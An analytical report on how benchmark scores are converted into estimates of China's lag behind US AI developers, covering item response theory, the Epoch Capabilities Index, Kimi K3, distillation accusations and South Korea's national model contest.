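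In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick to ask about press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that CAISI had lost two leaders since April and had stopped publishing its results on Chinese censorship, although the White House's plan calls for such evaluations. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and his letter relies on news stories. If the stories are right, the evaluator itself has reported selectively. A fixed deadline for publishing every assessment would make that much harder.

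Governments can also test with allies, because one government can't quietly suppress or change a result that another also holds. The Just Security article proposes making joint assessments permanent and notes that the United States and nine other governments already share testing methods through an international network. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a separate British assessment. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 in October and found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Allies are a good check on mistakes and political interference but a weaker one on errors built into a shared method, and Beijing may not regard them as neutral.

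A Chinese evaluation of the same models would do more to convince a skeptic. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, rated the safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it rated two of them high risk and nine medium risk, so CAICT was evidently willing to criticize Chinese companies. But it included no American models in that round and measured risk rather than ability, so its results can't confirm or refute CAISI's.

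### Open problems as tests with no answer key

An unsolved mathematical problem can serve as a held-out test without being kept secret, because there is no known solution for a model to have memorized. A program such as Lean can check every logical step of a formal proof, so evaluators don't have to rely on the developer's claim that it is correct.

AI models passed several such tests in late 2026.

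| Published | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | OpenAI | Proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus |
| Early November | Physical Superintelligence, a startup, using an unreleased Anthropic model | Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum computers |
| November 24 | OpenAI | A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, and a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture |
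| December 2 | Anthropic | A counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces |

OpenAI announced the first of these in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), with a version in Lean. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the quantum conjecture is named after, wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the linear programming question and the Hirsch conjecture the two big open problems in optimization. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's result passed computer proof checkers.

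All the results in the table came from OpenAI or Anthropic models. The public can't use at least two of these models, so the proofs show some ability that public rankings miss. They are strong evidence that American developers can produce such proofs, but much weaker evidence that Chinese developers can't, since a Chinese lab may not have tried or may not have spent enough.

Labs usually don't disclose how much a proof cost or how many failed attempts preceded it. Suppose two labs have equally good models that each solve 1 percent of the open problems they attempt. A lab that pays for 1,000 attempts will announce about ten proofs, and a lab that pays for 100 will announce about one. Both counts would be accurate, but they would mostly measure the labs' budgets. Companies also choose which problems to attempt, and a model can build on decades of published partial results, as human mathematicians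 do.

A list of problems fixed in advance would show failures as well as successes. Epoch AI now keeps such a list, FrontierMath: Open Problems. If developers also reported how much computing they used on each problem, the list would allow a fair comparison between countries. However, each problem works as a test only until someone publishes a solution.

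## How scores are turned into a gap between countries

News reports usually give the gap between countries as a percentage or a number of months. Converting test scores into either figure involves several choices, which can change the result as much as contaminated questions can.

### Percentages

In Stanford HAI's comparison, the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena's scale and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. The lead of 39 points is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's score. A model with that lead should win about 56 percent of its contests against the other.

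The 2.7 percent has no such meaning, because Arena's formula uses only the difference between two scores. The site could add 1,000 points to every score without changing any prediction, and the same lead would then be 39/2,464, or 1.6 percent. If the site subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 8.4 percent. A percentage lead is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which Arena's scores, like temperatures in Celsius, don't have.

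Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes another percentage estimate of the gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg put China's shortfall at 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of around 3 percent, which may belong to the same series.

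The percentages may come from LiveBench, whose ranking ChinaTechNews also mentions. A model's LiveBench score is the share of questions it gets right, so the scale has a true zero. But the size of the gap depends on whether one counts right answers or wrong ones. If the leader gets 80 percent right and the follower gets 75.2 percent, the follower has 6 percent fewer right answers and 24 percent more wrong ones.

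The percentage gap between two models on a test like this also shrinks as both approach full marks. In the table below, the leader's odds of answering correctly are always 1.5 times the follower's.

| Leader's score (%) | Follower's score (%) | Gap as a share of the leader's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| 80 | 72.7 | 9.1 |
| 90 | 85.7 | 4.8 |
| 95 | 92.7 | 2.4 |

The gap falls about as far as the reported one did, from 15 percent to 3, although the follower's odds have not improved relative to the leader's. A falling percentage is therefore poor evidence of catching up unless the test has stayed equally hard for the leading models, though this doesn't prove that China's progress was an illusion.

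### Item response theory

Item response theory avoids this problem by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, on one scale. Psychometricians developed it for school and university exams. CAISI uses the simplest version, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

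*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The formula also gives the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), as e^(θ − δ). If models A and B attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is therefore

e^(θ_A − δ) / e^(θ_B − δ) = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

The difficulty cancels out, so if the formula is right, A's advantage in odds is the same on easy and hard tasks, and the gap no longer depends on how hard the test is.

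CAISI sets its scale so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 a score of 800. The 460-point difference is an odds ratio of 10^(460/400), or about 14. GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving, and 61 percent of those that V4 has a 10 percent chance of solving. On tasks that V4 solves 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5's advantage is less than 5 percentage points.

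Apart from a mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, none of CAISI's benchmarks gives a ratio above about 5, which makes the ratio of 14 look too high. Much of the difference probably comes from averaging, because the 14 applies to a single task and a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose V4 has a 5 percent chance on half the tasks and a 95 percent chance on the rest, for an average of 50 percent. With odds 14 times better on every task, GPT-5.5 would average 71 percent, and the ratio from the two averages would be only 2.5.

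The same method can compare models that never took the same test. Say an old model gets 50 percent on an old test and a new model gets 60 percent on a new one. A third model gets 90 percent on the old test and 20 percent on the new one. On the old test, the third model's odds are 9 times the old model's. On the new test, the new model's odds are 6 times the third model's. The new model's odds are therefore about 54 times the old model's, provided the tasks within each test are about equally hard. Chains like this are necessary because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes.

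In CAISI's method, the estimated gap depends mostly on tests that are still hard, because saturated tests lose influence without anyone having to remove them. The information a question provides about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time and about 0.01 for one it gets right 99 percent of the time, so it takes about 25 questions of the second kind to provide as much information as one of the first.

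CAISI also has to decide how much each subject should count, because statistics can't determine the right weights. It gives equal weight to computer security, programming, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A country whose models were strong in programming and weak in security would look better if programming had more weight.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's version of the method. It uses each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its result on each task, and it gives every benchmark a slope α as well as a difficulty *D*. A model with capability *C* should score

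σ(α(*C* − *D*))

The slope measures how quickly scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model whose capability improves from 150 to 155 sees its score rise from 50 to 73 percent. With a slope of 0.05, the score rises only to 56 percent. The same five-point improvement in capability can therefore raise scores much more on one benchmark than on another.

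The ECI scale is arbitrary, as Epoch AI explains. Adding the same number to every *C* and *D* leaves every prediction unchanged, so a percentage gap in ECI is as meaningless as one in Arena points. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it introduced the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the research group METR.

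Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. In its table with data up to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had 152.9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6, a gap of 8.3 points. In a newer table, they had 150.9 and 146.5, a gap of 4.4 points.

The index also inherits faults from the benchmarks. Some of its scores come from developers' own reports, though Epoch AI adds scores from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not they are favorable to the model. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, the index understates the gap. A single score also rests on the assumption that models have a single general ability, so a highly specialized model can score low even if it excels at its specialty.

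### From points to months

A gap in points means little to most readers, so analysts convert it into time. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leading country had a model as good as the follower's best model today. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to match the leader's best model today. If both countries improve at steady rates,

backward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ leader's pace

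forward-looking lag = gap in points ÷ follower's pace

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader had the follower's current score, and it can be measured from past results. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current score. It is a forecast, because nobody knows the follower's future pace, and it is longer than the backward-looking lag whenever the follower improves more slowly than the leader did.

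A country's lag in months depends on how fast the leader is improving as well as on the gap in scores. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. A follower 8 points behind is 16 months behind a leader that improves by 6 points a year, but 7 months behind one that improves by 14. A country's lag in months can therefore fall by more than half while the gap in ability stays the same.

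The gap in months also depends on which release dates are compared. Developers release models at intervals, and a new Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, has an ECI score of 151.6, which is between the scores of GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was 8.4 months behind if the gap is measured from GPT-5's release, and 5.0 months behind if it is measured from Gemini 3 Pro's.

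Epoch AI's rule gives the lower figure here. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. CAISI counts from the release of the matching model when it describes V4 as level with GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. Published lags therefore disagree partly because they are defined differently.

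It can be unclear which date to use as a model's release date. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so a model that matched o3 would be four months further behind if the gap were measured from the announcement rather than the release.

Statistical error matters less than these choices, at least in CAISI's case. GPT-5.5 came out about eight and a half months after GPT-5. If GPT-5 has the same score as V4, the American frontier gained 460 points in that time, or about 54 a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4, 28 points either way, therefore equals about half a month of progress.

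Some analysts draw a trend line through the scores of each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. This makes the gap depend less on when particular models happened to be released, but it can hide a sudden change. Analysts also have to choose where the lines start. Epoch AI found that the rate of improvement in frontier models nearly doubled in April 2024, so a straight line that starts earlier would understate recent American progress.

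The lag also depends on the date of the estimate. Once American developers have passed the best Chinese model, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so estimates made at a Chinese launch give the lowest figure. If a country improved its best model every six months and each new model was four months behind at release, the lag would grow from four months to ten between releases and average seven.

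### Epoch AI's estimates

Using its day-by-day rule, Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The longest lag was the earliest, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model surpassed it in May 2024. The average includes this early period, when Chinese developers were only starting, so it describes the three years as a whole better than it describes the present.

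The data for that estimate end around December 2025. Epoch AI's newer estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones instead of China with the United States, but the two gaps were very similar in the earlier data. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points.

The four-month lag is hard to reconcile with the 8-point gap. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure is probably at the low end of what the scores support, so comparing it with CAISI's eight-month figure doesn't show that China halved its lag.

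### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with earlier estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. But Moonshot acknowledged in its own announcement, *Kimi K3*, that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

scaling01 worked out the lag in several ways, with very different results.

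| Measure | What it mostly tests | Kimi K3's position |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks | Images, agent tasks and programming | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, on 19 of 35 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Agent tasks and short programming problems | 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Preliminary ECI score | A mix that includes hard mathematics, factual recall and chess puzzles | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
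| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | Behind a seven-month-old model, GPT-5.2 Pro |

Moonshot's list contains 12 benchmarks for images, 12 for agents, 8 for programming and 3 for reasoning and knowledge. As scaling01 points out, none tests computer security, long documents or serious mathematics. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks but beat Fable 5 on only 12. A count of wins gives a narrow win the same weight as a large loss, and the count would be different if Moonshot had replaced some of the image tests with mathematics.

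The second measure is an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. In July it combined nine evaluations (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 percent of the weight, so scaling01 considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability.

K3 scored between Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. The estimate of about a month and a half is based only on those intervals. If Anthropic had released Fable 5 on the same day as K3, the first American model to score above K3 would have been GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lower figure would have been one week, even though the models' abilities would have been the same. The lag estimated from the trend lines is 2.9 months.

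For the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, with a margin of error from 153.9 to 158.2, using results published by Epoch AI and Moonshot. In Epoch AI's table from the spring, the lower end matches the American models of December 2025 and the upper end GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The uncertainty in the score alone therefore allows a lag of about three to seven months. The trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months.

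Fable 5 had an ECI score of 160, about 4.5 points above K3's. By the rough rule about task length, K3 could complete tasks a little over half as long as those Fable 5 could complete.

Hard mathematics was K3's weakest area. The Decoder reports that K3 scored about 39 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90. K3 also did badly in computer security. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

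K3 ranked first in Arena's public vote on building web pages, scoring 1,679 against 1,631 for Fable 5. With that lead, it would be expected to win about 57 percent of their contests. The ECI leaves out rankings of this kind because it uses only scores between 0 and 1. This may make K3 look further behind than a broader index would, whereas Moonshot's omission of hard mathematics made it look closer.

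Leaked questions can't explain all of Kimi K3's good results, because the model also did well on a private test. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it came second on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work with thousands of input files, scoring 1,543 against 1,574 for Fable 5. It was expensive to run and took nearly an hour per task.

K3 was thus near the frontier in some kinds of work and more than half a year behind in others. Four to five months is a reasonable summary of the overall gap, but a security official or a web designer would do better to look at the gap in their own field. K3 also wasn't clearly a break with the past, since its preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*.

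The forecasts differ even more than the measurements. scaling01's trend lines have Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the ECI trend has Chinese models reaching its estimated level in March 2027. This forward-looking lag of 11 months is nearly twice the backward-looking lag of 6.1 months, because American scores had been rising faster. The margin of error, 9 to 14 months, assumes that the trend will continue.

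### Estimates from October to December 2026

For about two months after K3, Chinese developers released no flagship model, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several models (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). By October, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot then launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the gap to 3 points. By December 4, the gap was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

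K3.1 Pro was still the same model, so the gap most likely widened the second time because American companies released stronger ones. If K3.1 Pro's score had not changed, it went from about 6 percent behind to 20 percent behind in six weeks. A newspaper could accurately have reported near parity in October and a large American lead in December.

Comparing index points over longer periods is riskier still. K3 scored 57 on the index in July, but EconoTimes gives K3.1 Pro a score of 46 or 47. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3 with higher benchmark scores, so Artificial Analysis must have made its index harder in between.

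On another index, Progress Index v1, K3.1 Pro is only 93 days behind an American model, EconoTimes reports. On the same index, the American company Amazon took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5 with its Ergo model. The gap between two companies in one country can evidently be larger than the gap between countries.

In computer security, the lag has been fairly stable. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Chinese model matched the American one, released in June, on three new simulated networks. Kimi was therefore about four months behind when it launched in October, or about five when Moonshot published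 the weights in November. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

Other figures from late November are forecasts. Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricts Chinese companies' access to chips and to American models' outputs, according to Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If other Chinese developers slowed down as much, the longer wait between releases would add three months to China's average lag, even if each new model launched as close to the frontier as the last.

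The best current estimate of the Chinese lag is therefore about four to eight months. It is closer to four months for a new Chinese model in one of its stronger fields, and closer to eight in hard mathematics or in the months just before a release.

### Countries without a frontier developer

The same calculation works for any country with a model to test. France's Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, and Epoch AI gave it an ECI score of 134.9. American developers had passed that level in September 2024, so by Epoch AI's rule France was about eight months behind. The estimate is very rough, because the margin of error on the score spans more than 11 points.

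Most countries have no developer whose models appear in these tables. These countries have no score to assign a date to, so their lag is undefined rather than long.

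## What a model's score says about the country behind it

A model's test score can be accurate and still overstate what its country could do alone, because the developers may have trained the model on foreign models' answers or built it from foreign weights. Scores can also understate what a country can do, because outsiders usually test only released models.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. In the original 2015 method, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that outsiders can't use this method on the leading commercial models, because their paid interfaces don't reveal enough about these probabilities.

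Developers therefore collect text instead. They send the teacher many prompts, discard the bad answers and train the student to reproduce the good ones. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote.

Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small Llama model trained on questions and answers alone scored 3 percent on GSM8k, a grade-school arithmetic test. It scored 52 to 55 percent when trained on reasoning from three American commercial models. Part of that gain probably came just from learning to write out the steps, since the model scored below 1 percent before any of this training. On MATH, a harder test, the reasoning raised its score only from 11 percent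 to between 12 and 16.

Distillation could help more with tasks that resemble the developer's chosen prompts than with other tasks. Suppose it adds 20 points on similar tasks and 2 points on all others. If 90 percent of a benchmark resembles the prompts, the score rises by 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 2 = 18.2 points. If only 30 percent of a company's real work does, the gain there is 7.4 points. Unlike a memorized answer, the gain on similar tasks is real ability, so it would also appear on a fresh test of the same kind. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar point in an April 2026 memo, warning that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS International.

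The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could explain the uneven results of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a computer security test on which the leading American models averaged 76 percent. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of such help.

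However, Kimi K3 was also weak on very hard mathematics, which there is no reason for safety filters to block. Its successor matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of the British institute's simulated networks, so if the filters work, Moonshot must have found another way to teach those skills.

Research on whether distilled models cope worse with new tasks is also mixed. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues warn that distillation can make models more alike and less able to handle complex or novel tasks. But *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which tested distillation during pretraining, found larger gains on text unlike the training data (up to 8.9 percent) than on text like it (up to 4.3 percent). Most developers would use Claude's answers at a different stage of training, so neither paper settles the question for Chinese models.

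### The evidence against Chinese developers

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defenses and collect its models' outputs (Taipei Times, 2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave counts for three companies. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign from April 22 to June 5 (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026).

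Interconnects estimated the volume of text from Moonshot and MiniMax by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The last column below uses the same assumption for each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290–720 |

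For comparison, the worked examples used to train the open model Olmo 3 totaled about 20 billion tokens. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek's share was negligible, but the other two companies had collected enough to improve a model meaningfully. The table covers only traffic that Anthropic detected, and it doesn't show how much of the text the companies used.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It hasn't published the records, and it has an interest in the outcome because it competes with Moonshot and supports controls on chip exports to China.

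The US government made its own accusation on September 8. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes an advisory in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of alleging that Beijing directed them. They argued that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it took.

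None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific.

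The Chinese officials are right that distillation is standard. Anthropic itself calls it "widely used and legitimate", and American labs use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The legal dispute is about permission, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. For judging national standing, permission matters less than whether a developer could have reached the same score without distilling a foreign model.

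Some evidence of distillation doesn't depend on American companies or agencies. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found researchers openly describing the practice. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 bilingual training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. These documents confirm that Chinese developers distill American models, but the projects they describe are far smaller than the alleged campaigns.

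### What China would lose without access

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that losing access to other models' outputs would do Chinese companies little harm. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also trains on such outputs. In his account, they mostly give a model a starting point, and the big gains come later from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed with R1 that a model can learn to reason without that starting point, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write examples, as American companies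 do, but this is slower and more expensive.

This argument leaves out other uses of a teacher model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says some labs use Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. Beren himself names varied tasks and reliable grading as two of the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning, and a strong foreign model can help with both.

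ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, offers a rough comparison because its founder told its AI team in July that the company would not use distillation as a shortcut. *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (杨, 2026) relays a report that employees see this policy as one reason ByteDance trails its Chinese rivals. A lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason, since the company was considering capital spending of $70 billion for 2026.

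Zhu Wenjia, one of the AI team's leaders, explained the policy in December. According to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), he thinks a few trillion tokens of distilled data would quickly make a model more capable, but the team would then be unable to tell how good its own pretraining was and would learn little about how to make such data itself. He also expects distillation to lose value as models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

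If he is right, distilling raises a developer's score today but leaves it with less of the experience it would need to continue alone. However, one company is weak evidence. ByteDance differs from its rivals in other ways, and its staff have a reason to prefer an explanation in which the company fell behind because of its principles.

Dating the effect from test scores hasn't worked well either. scaling01 found that Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, starting between about August and October 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could several other causes scaling01 lists, including heavy training for the skills the index tests, the general ease of catching up, and luck.

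A complete loss of access is also hard to imagine. Anthropic already doesn't sell Claude in China, and the labs got around this through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting for covert distillation that amounts to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Even if such measures worked, existing Chinese models would keep what they had learned. Later models would cost more and probably lag further behind, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many months further.

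### Building on foreign weights

A developer can also start from weights that a foreign company has published. This is legal if the license allows it, and both American and Chinese developers do it. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. A tally by company headquarters counts those products as American.

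South Korea had to decide how much borrowing to allow in a state contest for a national AI model. In August 2025, the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It planned to eliminate teams in stages and to support the rest with chips and data. The ministry wanted models that the teams had designed and pretrained themselves, not fine-tuned foreign ones. Its rules were less clear about smaller borrowings, and in January 2026 critics accused three of the teams of reusing Chinese work.

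| Team | Accusation | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Upstage | Its model was derived from the weights of a Zhipu (Z.ai) model | It had trained from scratch, and showed its training records |
| Naver Cloud | It had used the image encoder from an Alibaba Qwen model | It had, but the core language model was its own |
| SK Telecom | Its code for running the model resembled DeepSeek's | That code had no bearing on how it had trained the weights |

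The case against Upstage rested on a weak test. Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another Korean AI company, had compared small sets of numbers called layer-normalization weights in the two models and found a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that two lists are proportional. But these weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so they look alike even in unrelated models. If two lists vary independently around the same average, with a spread equal to a share *r* of that average, their expected similarity is about

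1 / (1 + *r*²)

For a spread of 10 percent, that comes to 0.99. Upstage presented its records at a public session, and Ko apologized for not checking his claim thoroughly enough.

The ministry announced its decision on January 15. It ruled that a team must at least start from blank weights and train them itself. Naver had scored well enough to stay in the contest, but the ministry eliminated it for failing this condition. It also eliminated NC AI, whose scores were too low. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and in February the ministry gave a vacant place to another startup, Motif Technologies.

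Naver's elimination shows that a model can score well without being built independently. The ministry's rule doesn't cover every kind of dependence, since a team could train a model from scratch on text written by a foreign model and still comply. The rule is also strict about a component that Naver could probably have replaced. A company that has downloaded open weights can keep using them if relations worsen, and loses only the later versions. Its ability to build a replacement depends on its staff, data and computing power, which its score doesn't measure.

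### Models that companies have not released

Published lags normally start from the date a model becomes available outside the company, but the developer has it earlier. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Anthropic launched it 42 days later, on April 7, as part of a program called Project Glasswing. The internal version in February may not have been the same as the one launched.

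To compare what two countries' developers can do, the lag needs a correction for both sides' delays:

lag in ability = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

By scaling01's measure, which compares release dates, Kimi K3 lagged by 4.4 to 5.3 months. If the American developer had used its model internally for 42 days (1.4 months) before release and Moonshot had released K3 immediately, the actual lag would be 5.8 to 6.7 months. If both had waited 42 days, it would still be 4.4 to 5.3 months. The 42 days are only an illustration, because Mythos Preview was well above K3's level and its dates don't affect K3's backward-looking lag.

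The delay between internal access and release affects the forward-looking lag. scaling01 forecasts that a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch. The lag becomes 12.4 months if counted from when Anthropic's employees first had access. The public had to wait even longer, until June 9, for a model with almost the same estimated score, Claude Fable 5. Freifeld reports that the Commerce Department restricted the latest Mythos and Fable models three days later, and that Anthropic then disabled access to them worldwide. A count of available models would have missed this American ability, although Anthropic still had it.

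Much less is public about unreleased Chinese models. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of that model's launch. Anthropic could see what MiniMax was trying to teach its own model, but not how good that model was.

Zhu's remarks are slightly more informative because he presumably knows what ByteDance has not released. He acknowledged in December that the company was still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes a secret ByteDance lead unlikely, but it is evidence about only one company. Outsiders will tend to overestimate the American lead if they assume that Chinese labs release everything at once, and to underestimate it if they ignore American release delays.

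### Developers that belong to two countries

Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and Britain, so the figures for either country depend on how an analyst counts those models.

On Epoch AI's capabilities index for December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, and the highest-scoring Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3.

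| How Gemini counts | American lead over China | Britain's position |
|---|---|---|
| American only | 8.7 points | No score from Gemini |
| British only | 6.7 points | First in the world |
| Both | 8.7 points | Tied for first with the United States |

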